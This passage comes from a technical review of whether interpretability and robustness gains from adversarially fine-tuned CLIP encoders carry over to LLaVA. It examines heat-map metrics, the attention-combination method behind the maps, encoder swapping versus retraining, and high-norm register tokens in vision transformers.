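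The paper shows three photographs, with questions about what some people are doing, where a place could be, and what is inside a room. With the fine-tuned encoder, the maps have less scattered heat and highlight the objects the words refer to. Gong and colleagues conclude that the improvement in interpretability transfers to LLaVA without making its sentences worse.

They also suggest that the maps can explain mistakes. One answer about the room mentions a cat on the bed, and they infer from the map that LLaVA mistook a black bag for a cat. This is plausible and would be easy to check by painting over the bag and seeing whether the answer still mentions a cat, but they don't report doing so.

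The two encoders also led to different answers. For the street scene, one answer mentions a food truck, while the other mentions a large building that might be a castle or a monument. If a word appears in only one answer, there is no matching map to compare it with. A word that appears in both, such as "bed", follows different words in each answer, and those earlier words also influence the language model's attention. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from the wording of the answers.

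Three pairs of answers are too few to show that quality held up. *SLADE* (Hossain, 2025) provides better evidence. It scored LLaVA-13B with several encoders, including some from FARE, the similar method that aims at robustness. With FARE at 4/255, captioning scores fell from 125.9 to 124.4 on COCO and from 83.0 to 80.3 on Flickr30k. Question-answering scores fell from 61.3 to 55.5 on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and from 43.3 to 42.5 on VizWiz. Gong and colleagues' method probably also leaves LLaVA's captions about as good and makes its answers to some kinds of question noticeably worse, since it and FARE reduce CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by nearly the same amount.

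### Scores on 144 images

To get numbers for LLaVA's maps, Gong and colleagues designed a classification test:

1. Take the Imagenette images that also have an object mask. There are 144.
2. Ask LLaVA to choose one of Imagenette's ten class names, such as "church" or "golf ball", and to output only the name.
3. Make a map for each token of the response. A name usually takes one to three tokens, and the test also includes the colon before it and the marker that ends the response.
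4. Score every map against the mask. For each measure, keep the highest value among the tokens.

They ran the test with the original encoder, their own and FARE's. The Gini index appears here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Original CLIP | FARE | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 25.29 | not reported | 29.16 |
| Pointing game | 5.56 | 5.56 | 7.64 |
| Energy pointing game | 19.71 | 21.47 | 21.82 |
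| Average precision | 28.77 | 32.11 | 33.30 |
| Mask-IoU | 4.13 | 4.39 | 4.78 |

The new encoder improved every measure, but only slightly. In the pointing game, the score rose from 5.56% to 7.64% of 144 images, or from 8 images to 11. Even in the best case, where the new encoder gained three images and lost none, chance alone would make all three differences favour the same encoder one time in four. The new encoder's lead over FARE in the pointing game is the same three images.

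These low scores are stranger than the small gain. Even with the best token for each image, the hottest point hit the object in only 11 of the 144 images (7.64%). A randomly placed point would do as well if the objects filled about a thirteenth of the image, and churches and garbage trucks usually fill more than that. Original CLIP's simple gradient maps, which Gong and colleagues describe as looking largely random, still hit the object in 25.77% of the images in the full set of masks.

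Something must therefore be drawing the hottest points away from the objects. Gong and colleagues point to patches in dull background areas whose tokens have unusually large values. This is a known problem that their fine-tuning doesn't fully remove, and they say these patches strongly affect the scores. If so, the pointing game here mostly measures where those patches are.

Keeping only the best token's score also makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a response has four tokens, and each token's map independently has a 2% chance of hitting the object. The best of the four then hits in $1 - 0.98^4 \approx 7.8\%$ of images, which is about the new encoder's score. This rule can also favor encoders whose maps vary more from token to token. The best-scoring map may belong to the colon or the end marker, although a user would probably look at the map for "church". Gong and colleagues don't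 break the scores down by token or report how often LLaVA chose the right class.

Average precision gives the best evidence of a real change. It depends on the ranking of all the pixels, so a few background patches with high values can't dominate it as easily. The fine-tuned encoder raised it by 4.53 points and FARE raised it by 3.34, while energy rose by 2.11 and 1.76 points respectively. Two encoders with different training losses moved the scores in the same direction, which makes an accident less likely. The size of FARE's gains also suggests that most of the effect comes from adversarial training in general. But both encoders were tested on the same 144 images with the same method of making maps, and the paper gives no error bars for these scores.

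In the appendix, Gong and colleagues call this test a preliminary exploration and say that no established metrics exist for explanations of vision-language models. But the abstract states without qualification that their method makes these models more interpretable.

They also acknowledge that saliency maps mainly show that an object is present and poorly represent orientation or spatial arrangement. In one of their examples, CLIP's maps fail to distinguish "left" from "right". The LLaVA test asks only for the name of an object, so better scores on it would be little evidence about an answer to "Which cup is closer to the edge?"

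### Which encoder's gain should have transferred?

The published numbers can't be used to calculate what share of the encoder's gain transferred to LLaVA, because the two gains come from different encoders. The encoder's rise from 25.77% to 71.15% was measured on ViT-B/16. Gong and colleagues don't name the encoder they put into LLaVA, but it must have been larger, because LLaVA-1.5's projector takes 1,024 numbers per patch token and ViT-B/16 produces only 768.

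The paper's comparison with FARE, which probably used ViT-L/14, lists the fine-tuned encoder's scores next to the LLaVA scores. The paper has no localisation scores for an unmodified ViT-L/14, so we know roughly how good the larger encoder's maps were after fine-tuning, but not how much they had improved.

The types of map differ too. The theory behind the fine-tuning predicts sparser gradients with respect to pixels, but the LLaVA test uses attention weights, so the theory makes no clear prediction about the measured result. A direct counterpart to those gradients would be the gradient of the probability that LLaVA gives to "church" with respect to each pixel, but Gong and colleagues report no such map.

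Part of the change in the maps could also come from a coarser patch grid, if the fine-tuned encoder and the original CLIP used different image sizes. The researchers fine-tuned all their encoders on 224 by 224 pixel images, but LLaVA-1.5 normally uses 336 by 336. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the smaller size gives a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 patch tokens instead of 576. They don't explain how they dealt with this, or whether the original CLIP in the comparison used the same size.

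### A map made from two kinds of attention

The way the maps are built causes a more serious problem than the small sample. Gong and colleagues used a public tool called VLM-Visualizer, which combines the language model's attention with the encoder's. Its developer, zjysteven (2024), in *Visualizing the attention of vision-language models*, describes it as a work in progress with many debatable design choices. Naqvi (2025), in *Visualising VLM attention*, adapted the tool to another model, and that code shows the steps:

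1. For the word in question, average the language model's attention weights over all heads and layers.
2. Keep only the weights on the visual tokens and rescale them to sum to one. Call the weight on visual token $i$ $w_i$.
3. In the encoder, average the attention weights between patches over all heads and layers. Call the attention that patch $i$ pays to patch $j$ $A_{ij}$.
4. Compute the heat at patch $j$ as

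$$M_j = \sum_i w_i A_{ij}.$$

*Pulling Back the Curtain on VLM Attention* (Naqvi, 2025) explains that the result is a weighted average of 576 encoder maps, one per patch. The language model's attention supplies only the weights. The encoder computes its attention without access to the question, so $A$ is the same whatever the user asks.

An encoder swap changes $A$ directly. The combined map can therefore become sharper even if the language model's attention $w$ stays exactly the same.

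Suppose an image has four patches, with a dog in patches 1 and 2 and a beach in patches 3 and 4. With either encoder, the language model puts 70% of its weight for the word "dog" on the beach patches. In the original encoder, each patch puts 0.4 of its attention on itself and 0.2 on each of the others. In the fine-tuned encoder, every patch attends most to patch 1. Patches 1 and 2 each put 0.7 of their attention on patch 1 and 0.1 on each of the other three. Patches 3 and 4 each put 0.5 on patch 1, 0.3 on themselves, and 0.1 on each of the remaining two.

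The heat at patch 1 is then $0.1(0.4) + 0.2(0.2) + 0.4(0.2) + 0.3(0.2) = 0.22$ with the original encoder and $0.1(0.7) + 0.2(0.7) + 0.4(0.5) + 0.3(0.5) = 0.56$ with the new one. The same calculation gives the heat at the other patches.

| | Patch 1 (dog) | Patch 2 (dog) | Patch 3 (beach) | Patch 4 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's attention $w$, both encoders | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
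| Combined map, original encoder | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Combined map, new encoder | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The hottest point moves from the beach to the dog. The share of heat on the dog rises from 0.46 to 0.66, average precision from 0.42 to 0.75, and the Gini index from 0.05 to 0.35. These scores improve even though the language model attends mostly to the beach in both cases. For its final figures, Naqvi's code also divides each encoder map by its highest value before combining them, which would give the dog 0.65 of the heat instead of 0.66.

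Some evidence suggests that $A$ did change in the real experiment. Gong and colleagues show that the class token's attention to the patches in CLIP's last layer picks out finer details after fine-tuning. The tool uses the attention weights between patches instead, but it would be surprising if only the class token's attention had changed. They report nothing separately for $w$.

They could have scored $w$ by itself. Naqvi points out that a map of the language model's attention alone would be coarse, because each patch would have one uniform colour. That is a drawback in a figure, but a 24-by-24 grid is fine enough for a pointing game, and the result would show whether the swap changed the language model's attention.

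The combined map could also hide a real improvement, for example if the new encoder made the language model attend more to the dog but the encoder's patches all attended to a corner of the sky. zjysteven noticed that some seemingly random areas receive attention for every word. The small gains on 144 images could therefore understate a change in the language model as easily as overstate it.

Rescaling $w$ also removes information about how much the language model attends to the image. In zjysteven's example, LLaVA reads a line of code in a picture, and about 45% of its attention goes to visual tokens when it produces the word "apple". In Naqvi's example with another model, the share ranges from 10% to 33% over a sentence about a cat. After rescaling, a model that gave the image 45% of its attention could have the same map as one that gave it 5%, even though the second may be answering mostly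 from the text of the question.

The tool also gives all 32 layers equal weight when it averages over them. The words in LLaVA pick up image content mainly around layer 8, so much of $w$ comes from layers where attention to the image may have made no difference to the answer. zjysteven borrowed most of this averaging step from *attention* by mattneary, who warns in the code's description that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation.

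A sharper map can influence people even when it isn't a better explanation. Gong and colleagues tested 20 people on Grad-CAM maps of CLIP, not LLaVA. Each person saw 20 photographs, each with four maps, one for each possible class, and had to pick the map for the correct class. The class names were hidden, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| CLIP's own prediction | Participants' accuracy, original encoder | Participants' accuracy, fine-tuned encoder |
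|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73% | 74% |
| Wrong | 40% | 65% |

Cleaner maps made almost no difference when CLIP was right, but they helped people find the true class when it was wrong. That is useful for someone who wants the right label, but it doesn't help explain the error, because people chose the map for the class that CLIP had rejected. Gong and colleagues also noticed that participants often chose the sparsest map. They take this as support for making maps sparse, but it is also a reason to worry about LLaVA. If people trust sparse maps, and swapping the encoder can make maps sparser without affecting the language model's attention, people may become more confident for no good reason.

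### The layer measured and the layer used

The evidence about neurons is even less relevant to LLaVA, because the CLIP-Dissect scores describe the last layer's class token, which never reaches LLaVA-1.5's language model. Deleting that layer, layer 24, would remove every neuron that Gong and colleagues scored in the larger CLIP model without changing LLaVA-1.5's answers. A later version of LLaVA leaves out the same token and layer, according to its configuration on Hugging Face.

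The finding is still relevant because fine-tuning adjusts all the encoder's layers, so neurons in layer 23 may also have become easier to name. The closest evidence is the cat detector from the second-to-last layer, but that is a single neuron from the smaller ViT-B.

The effect may also be weaker on the patch tokens than on the class token, because the training loss constrains the patch tokens only through the class token. In layer 24, the class token receives a weighted sum of content from the patches. Suppose it gives two patches a weight of 0.5 each, and an attack changes their values from 2 and 4 to 5 and 1. The class token receives 3 in both cases, so the loss doesn't change, but the two patch tokens that LLaVA receives are very different from what they were before the attack.

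Such an exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, because the encoder has 16 attention heads per layer and training covers more than a million images. The loss therefore somewhat constrains the patch tokens, but not any part of them that the class token doesn't collect. LLaVA may well use those parts, since it has to answer questions about small objects and their positions, which CLIP can often ignore when it matches an image to a caption.

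Gong and colleagues didn't measure any units inside LLaVA. They didn't check whether fine-tuning made the patch tokens from layer 23 or the visual tokens after the projector easier to name, or whether changing a named neuron in the encoder changed LLaVA's answer in the expected way. Their experiment therefore weakly supports the map claim and doesn't test the unit claim or the faithfulness claim.

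## Must the rest of the model be retrained around the new encoder?

Gong and colleagues put their encoder into a LLaVA whose projector and language model had been trained with the original CLIP, and they trained neither part further. Developers can instead train the projector and language model around the new encoder while keeping its weights fixed, or train all three together.

| Way of joining | What training changes | The encoder's own properties | Main risk |
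|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder swap | Nothing | Stay as they were | The old projector and language model don't fit the new features |
| Frozen encoder | Projector and language model | Stay as they were | The retrained parts rely on features that nobody has made interpretable |
| Joint training | Everything | Can drift | The encoder loses the properties that someone gave it |

Freezing the encoder used to be the norm. *Robust CLIP* describes most LVLMs of early 2024 as built that way, and LLaVA-1.5 also freezes its encoder.

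Researchers have mostly tested the three options for robustness to attacks, not for interpretability. Robustness is still a useful guide because adversarial fine-tuning produces both properties, and because researchers can measure robustness in the encoder and in the LVLM with attacks of the same size.

### Why LLaVA still works after a swap

Gong and colleagues justify the swap with a bound. Suppose the new encoder's noise-averaged embedding of an image lies within a distance $\lambda$ of the original embedding $I_x$. Then for any caption vector $T$ of length one,

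$$\big|\,T\cdot \mathbb{E}_z f_\theta(x+z) - T\cdot I_x\,\big| \le \lambda.$$

This is the inequality that let them train without captions, applied to the unaltered image. They also found that the noise is weak enough that the ordinary embedding stays close to the averaged one.

For example, suppose the original CLIP gives an image a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a wolf" and 0.25 to "a photo of a dog". If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the new similarity to "wolf" lies between 0.20 and 0.40. The two scores also tend to move together, because the captions are alike. If the caption vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are about 0.63 apart, so the gap between the scores can change by at most 0.1 × 0.63, or about 0.063. The original gap is only 0.05, so the new encoder could score "dog" higher. If $\lambda$ were 0.05, the gap could change by at most about 0.032, and "wolf" would still score higher.

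*Robust CLIP* contains a similar bound for embeddings of any length. The cosine similarity to a caption changes by at most $2/\lVert I_x\rVert$ times the distance between the old and new embeddings, where $\lVert I_x\rVert$ is the length of the old one. If the old embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 1 away, the similarity changes by at most 0.2.

Both bounds concern the embedding that CLIP computes from the class token. The patch tokens that LLaVA-1.5 uses instead can change completely even when $\lambda$ is zero. For example, shuffling the 1,024 numbers in every token into the same new order throughout the encoder, and rearranging all the weights to match, would leave the final embedding and CLIP's similarities to every caption unchanged. But LLaVA's projector would multiply each number by a weight meant for a different one, and its output would be useless.

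Fine-tuning doesn't shuffle the encoder like this because it starts from CLIP's weights and stays close to them. FARE, the robust encoder from *Robust CLIP*, was fine-tuned for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Staying close to the original weights probably does more than the bound to keep the patch tokens usable.

Comparing FARE with TeCoA, an older method, shows how much it helps to also pull the embedding towards the original. TeCoA starts from CLIP too, but it trains the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet images by their similarity to the category names. Its loss has no term that preserves the embeddings of images from other categories. The loss also depends only on the embedding's direction, so training can change its length. Tripling the length leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, but the projector then produces very different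 visual tokens.

LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering datasets was 76.2 with the original CLIP. With encoders trained on attacks of up to 4/255, it was 65.0 for FARE and 55.2 for TeCoA. FARE's training to keep embeddings close to the original ones therefore seems to help, but LLaVA remained usable even without it.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, trained an encoder with a looser constraint. Their loss compares the directions of the embeddings that the encoder being trained produces for the unaltered and attacked versions of an image, without using a fixed copy of CLIP. To stop the encoder from giving every image the same vector, they hold one embedding constant while the other moves towards it, then reverse the roles. LLaVA's caption score on unaltered COCO images was 122.3 with this encoder and 121.9 with the original CLIP, although they did not retrain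 the projector or the language model.

Later measurements in *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) were less favourable, with caption scores of 106.8 for Sim-CLIP, 117.3 for FARE and 126.5 for the original CLIP. Staying close to the original embedding seems to preserve caption quality, but a swapped-in encoder can work without it.

### How much robustness survives the swap

The caption scores here are CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones people wrote. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 100. In *Robust CLIP*, attacks of up to 4/255 lowered LLaVA's score on COCO from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE. The projector and language model were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the encoder.

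Other groups have since repeated this comparison, including Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Double Visual Defense* and Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The table gives LLaVA's scores on COCO before and after an attack of up to 4/255.

| Measured by | Original CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust CLIP* | 115.5 → 3.1 | 102.4 → 40.9 |
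| Hossain and Imteaj | 121.9 → 13.5 | 119.4 → 83.5 |
| Malik and colleagues, 2025 | 126.5 → 3.6 | 117.3 → 35.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 121.7 → 4.4 | 106.8 → 52.8 |
| Malik and colleagues, 2026 | 121.3 → 12.9 | 108.7 → 67.2 |

Every group found a large gain in robustness, but FARE's score under attack ranges from 35.1 to 83.5. The strength of the attack explains much of the spread. The 2026 figures come from a single attack, while the 2025 *Robust-LLaVA* figures come from a sequence that attacks the harder images again at higher numerical precision. When Malik and colleagues used only a single attack in that paper, FARE scored 61.1 instead of 35.1. Hossain and Imteaj probably also used a fairly weak attack, since even the original CLIP scored 13.5 under it, but that doesn't fully explain FARE's score of 83.5.

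Four of the five groups in the table found that FARE lowered scores on unaltered COCO images by 9 to 15 points, far more than the 1.5 points in Hossain's tests of the larger LLaVA-13B. Gong and colleagues' similar encoder may well have made LLaVA's captions noticeably worse too.

Wang and colleagues measured encoders both alone and inside LLaVA, so their results show whether an encoder's robustness is lost when it becomes part of a larger model. Under a 4/255 attack, the FARE encoder's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.8% to 35.4%, so it kept 50% of its accuracy. LLaVA with FARE kept 49% of its caption score on COCO and 46% of its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. With their own encoder, ΔCLIP, the figures were 80% on ImageNet, 83% on COCO and 80% on VQAv2.

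The close match is partly luck, because a caption score and an accuracy measure different things, and on photos of cars FARE kept only 20% of its zero-shot accuracy. Still, there is no sign that the projector and the language model cancel the encoder's robustness.

Adversarial fine-tuning with FARE must have made the patch tokens more stable, even though its loss constrains only the final embedding. An attack on LLaVA-1.5 can only work through the patch tokens, and LLaVA with FARE withstands many attacks that defeat it with the original CLIP. Other effects of the fine-tuning may therefore reach the patch tokens too, such as neurons that are easier to name, but nobody has shown that this one does.

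Attacks also seem to depend much more on the encoder than on the language model. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues found that images altered to fool one LLaVA often fooled others with encoders from the same family, but rarely fooled those with a different kind of encoder, even though all the models shared a language model. This helps explain why an encoder's robustness transfers so well, and is a reason not to assume that all its other properties transfer too.

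### Training the projector and language model around a frozen encoder

Swapping in a new encoder without retraining the rest of the model requires that the encoder's features still resemble CLIP's. Retraining the other parts removes that requirement, so developers can use an encoder trained on adversarial examples from the start. Such encoders can be much more robust because their training doesn't have to preserve CLIP's features.

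In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues used two encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained, first on captioned web images and then on ImageNet. They trained a LLaVA around each encoder with the standard recipe. With the larger encoder, LLaVA scored 76.6 on COCO under their strongest 4/255 attack, compared with 35.1 for FARE. On unaltered images, it scored 110.4 and FARE scored 117.3.

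The doubled robustness may not have come from training the other parts, because the new encoder is also larger, with about a billion weights compared with 304 million for CLIP's, and was trained on far more attacked images than FARE was. To isolate the benefit of retraining, someone would have to test the same encoder twice, once swapped into an existing model and once with the projector and language model trained around it.

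In their 2026 study, Malik and colleagues removed the difference in size. They also fine-tuned new versions of FARE and Sim-CLIP on 336-by-336-pixel images, which avoids the mismatch in patch grids that may affect Gong and colleagues' test. The AdvXLCLIP encoders in the table were trained adversarially on web images and captions. AdvXL-H is AdvXLCLIP-H with further adversarial training on ImageNet. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in images.

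| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, unaltered | COCO, attacked (4/255) | TextVQA, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 31.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 39.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 42.3 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 | 92.1 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained under attack on ImageNet only | 77.3 | 53.5 | 9.8 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the original CLIP encoder, nearly matches it on unaltered images, and keeps most of its score under attack, so robustness doesn't have to make LLaVA much worse. But comparing AdvXLCLIP-L with FARE doesn't isolate the benefit of retraining either, because the two encoders learned from very different data. The paper also calls FARE plug-and-play but lists it among models with standard LLaVA training, so it isn't clear whether LLaVA was retrained around FARE.

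The two H encoders are more informative about the limits of retraining. The extra training on ImageNet cut LLaVA's TextVQA score from 42.3 to 21.0 and its COCO score from 122.7 to 106.3, even though the projector and language model had been trained around each encoder. ImageNet's categories rarely require reading, so the encoder may have stopped representing writing clearly, and the projector and language model can only use what the encoder represents. Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned on ImageNet, so retraining might not repair all the damage in their case either, though they made only two passes through the data.

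Malik and colleagues found a way to predict, with little compute, which encoders will work well in LLaVA. For each encoder $\phi_r$, they trained one matrix $W$ so that $W\phi_r(x)$ pointed in nearly the same direction as CLIP's embedding of the image $x$. They then measured the aligned encoder's zero-shot accuracy under adversarial attack. Encoders trained on web images and captions did well both in this test and later in LLaVA, while those trained only on ImageNet did poorly in both.

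Freezing the encoder has a clear advantage for interpretability because its weights don't change, so the names of its neurons and sparse features stay as accurate as they were before. The retrained language model may still rely on other features. Training rewards it for predicting the next word of the answer, so an obscure combination of features is as useful as a nameable one if it predicts the word equally well.

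Retraining also makes comparisons of heat maps harder to interpret. If only the encoder changes, any difference in the language model's attention to an image must come from the encoder's features or from a change in the answer's wording. After retraining, the difference may also come from the language model's new weights, which can vary between training runs even with the same encoder.

### When the encoder trains too

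Joint training is the only option that can destroy an encoder's properties. The usual loss rewards only correct words, so if a less stable or less readable feature gives slightly better answers, training will move the encoder towards it.

In a 2026 study, Malik and colleagues tested how retraining the encoder affects robustness. They built LLaVA on AdvXLCLIP-L and trained it on attacked images. When they trained only the projector and the language model, LLaVA's average caption score under the strongest 8/255 attack was 43.5. When they trained the encoder as well, it was 35.1, though scores on unaltered images rose slightly. The encoder lost some of the robustness it had gained from a much larger set of images, even though the new training also optimized for robustness. Joint training without attacks is even less likely to preserve it.

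Wang and colleagues also let the encoder train, but at one-twentieth of the learning rate used for the other parts. They first trained a LLaVA around a frozen ΔCLIP, then compared it with a version trained on attacked images. With training attacks of up to 8/255, accuracy on VQAv2 under attacks of the same size rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. The low learning rate may have protected the encoder. But they give no results for adversarial training with the encoder frozen, so changes to the encoder may have contributed nothing to the gain, or even reduced it.

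Neither group could produce robustness this way from the original CLIP. Wang and colleagues report that the model crashed completely. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on unaltered images and to zero under the strongest attack. It seems the encoder must be robust before the language model can learn from attacked images. Nobody has tested whether interpretability behaves the same way. If it does, developers should build it into the encoder first rather than expect it to emerge from training the whole model.

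There is also some direct evidence that named concepts change in further training. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, fine-tuned LLaVA to focus on places, colours or sentiments in images. They compared concepts before and after, as follows:

1. Pick a word that appears in many captions, such as "bus", and collect the language model's internal vectors for it, one per image.
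2. Sort the vectors into 20 clusters and treat the centre of each cluster as a concept.
3. Name each concept by the words that the model's output layer ranks highest for it.
4. Repeat this with the fine-tuned model, match each old concept to the new one with the most similar direction, and count how many of their words agree.

If a concept's words are "street", "city", "car" and "red" before fine-tuning and "street", "city", "district" and "building" afterwards, the overlap is 50%.

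Some concepts kept most of their words and became more specific to the new task, while others changed completely. The overlap with the original words also fell as training went on. Labels from before the fine-tuning may therefore be roughly right for some concepts and wrong for others, so an auditor would have to recheck them all.

However, the changes were partly predictable. For each concept, Khayatan and colleagues averaged the shift of its vectors between the two models and added this average to the old concept. The result was usually closer to the fine-tuned concept than the old concept was. The method worked better when the individual vectors had shifted in a similar direction, with a correlation of 0.65 for the model that had learned to focus on colours. Developers might be able to update some labels instead of starting again, at least for concepts whose vectors shift consistently.

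These concepts come from the language model, not the encoder, so the experiment doesn't show whether joint training changes the names of the encoder's neurons. The fine-tuning was also designed to change what LLaVA focused on. Broader training may disturb the concepts less, or may disturb more of them by a smaller amount.

### From robustness to interpretability

Robustness transfers so readily because limiting how far an attack can move the visual tokens also limits how much it can change the language model's output. If an attack can move the tokens by at most $r$, and each unit of movement changes the output by at most $L$, then the attack can change the output by at most $Lr$. Making the visual tokens more stable lowers this limit, however the language model uses them.

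A projector can preserve an encoder's robustness to small attacks and still make its features harder to read. Suppose one number in the encoder's output tracks cats and another tracks cars, so a cat gives (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1). A projector that outputs their sum and their difference turns these into (1, 1) and (1, −1). All distances grow by the same factor, about 1.41, so small attacks still cause only small changes. But the first output now responds equally to cats and cars, and the second no longer tracks either of them alone. The projector keeps all the information, but its individual outputs are harder to name.

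If a new encoder makes LLaVA's answers more robust to attacks with a per-pixel limit, the gradients of those answers with respect to the pixels have probably become smaller in the $\ell_1$ norm, which limits the effect of such attacks. Smaller gradients don't by themselves make a heat map of those gradients sharper. If every gradient value shrinks to a tenth, the norm does too, but the map looks the same and keeps its Gini index. In Lunk and colleagues' image classifiers, adversarial training made gradients both smaller and sparser, so sparser gradients in LLaVA are plausible, but the swap experiments measured only how well the answers held up.

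Some models also combine several encoders, and a weak one can undo the robustness of another. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues trained a LLaVA that used both their large robust encoder and the original CLIP. Under a single 4/255 attack, its COCO score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone. The language model had learned to use both encoders, so an attack could work through the weaker one. In such a model, an interpretable encoder's features would likewise explain only part of what the language model received.

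Encoders that produce clearer gradient maps can also make a model's answers less reliable. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are in an image. LLaVA's average score, which penalises both false alarms and missed objects, was 85.9 with the original CLIP, 77.8 with FARE and 84.8 with ΔCLIP. FARE, like Gong and colleagues' encoder, gives CLIP clearer gradient maps, so swapping it in for better explanations would make LLaVA worse at recognising which objects are present. ΔCLIP avoids most of this loss, but it needed adversarial training on billions of images and a LLaVA trained around it.

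## Do attention artifacts in the encoder reach the language model?

Gong and colleagues blamed LLaVA's low heat-map scores partly on a few dull background patches whose tokens have unusually large values. Many vision transformers produce such tokens, and researchers know how to remove them from an encoder. If removing them cleans the encoder's attention maps, the language model's attention to the image may become cleaner too, which provides a second way to test transfer.

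### Background patches that store something else

The norm of a token is the length of its vector, so a token with vector (3, 4) has norm 5. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels or captions. About 2% of its patch tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the rest. The class token attends strongly to these high-norm tokens, which puts bright spots on the attention map in places such as an empty sky. The high-norm tokens emerge in the middle layers, on patches that look almost the same as their neighbours.

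Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token at a time to find out what the tokens contain. The results are percentages of correct answers.

| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | not tested |
| Category (ImageNet) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
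| Model of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

High-norm tokens hold less information about their own patches than other tokens do, and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

They trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, to give the network somewhere else to store this information. Registers belong to no patch, and the encoder discards them at the end. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three kinds of model they trained, including OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and classification accuracy stayed about the same. Other benefits varied by model. With a method that finds objects by comparing patch features, registers raised DINOv2's success rate on one dataset from 35.3% to 55.4% but lowered OpenCLIP's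 from 38.8% to 37.1%. LLaVA's encoder is much closer to OpenCLIP than to DINOv2.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, checked these claims on more architectures. Registers again cleaned DINOv2's attention maps, but DINOv2 was the only model with trained registers available to them, so they couldn't tell whether registers help elsewhere. The original account of high-norm tokens held for a small OpenCLIP model, where these tokens predicted the image's category more accurately than ordinary ones (69.48% against 59.22%). It did not hold for PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage. In PVT, high-norm tokens predicted the category less accurately than ordinary ones (63.54% against 69.29%) and predicted their own position perfectly.

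They also found bright spots in the attention maps of one DINOv2 model where the tokens did not have high norms. A remedy that targets high-norm tokens would miss these spots.

### Moving the high norms out of the image

Training an encoder again with registers is expensive, and an LVLM's projector and language model might then need retraining too. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add a register to a finished encoder. In a small OpenCLIP model, they traced the high norms to the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations at the affected positions. They call such neurons register neurons. The method goes like this:

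1. Run a set of images through the encoder and note which patch tokens have a norm above a threshold.
2. For each neuron in the layers before the high norms appear, average its activation at those positions. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, ten in this model.
3. Add one extra token to the input, with every number set to zero.
4. When the encoder processes a new image, copy each register neuron's highest activation into the extra token, and set that neuron to zero at all other tokens.

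If a register neuron has activations of 0.2, 9 and 0.1 on three patches, Jiang and colleagues set all three to 0 and set its activation on the extra token to 9. The high norm then forms on the extra token, and the attention moves there too. Giving random neurons the same large activations didn't have this effect, so the register neurons do seem to cause the high norms.

Setting the neurons to zero without adding a register reduced the encoder's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. With the register, accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

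Jiang and colleagues also restored the damaged encoder to the full 71.3% without a register. An attention head compares one token's query vector with another token's key vector to set how much attention the first gives the second, then copies over the second token's value vector in that proportion. The researchers gave each head an extra key and value, computed by averaging the register's keys and values over 1,000 images. These vectors are the same for every image, so they carry no information about the current one. For this task at least, CLIP seems to need somewhere to send its attention more than it needs the information stored in the high-norm tokens.

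The register improved OpenCLIP's own attention maps by some measures. When Jiang and colleagues turned the class token's attention into a mask of the object, the register raised the overlap with the true mask from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered pixel accuracy from 76.0% to 74.2%.

They also used register neurons to show how thoroughly a high norm replaces a patch's own content. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone has written another object's name on it. Moving the high norms onto the patches with the writing cut this trick's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. A visual token made from a high-norm patch therefore probably gives a language model little information about that part of the picture.

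### The test in LLaVA

Jiang and colleagues then applied the method to LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which combines a large CLIP encoder with the language model Llama 3. They selected 100 register neurons out of about 100,000 and added one register. They did not pass this register to the language model, so the model received the usual number of visual tokens, but none of them had the high norms anymore. They did not change any weights.

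They measured the effect on answers with eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Mainly tests | Original | With register |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | Resistance to illusions and false assumptions | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| MMVet | Open-ended questions | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| MMMU | University subjects | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| OCRBench | Reading text | 41.6 | 41.3 |
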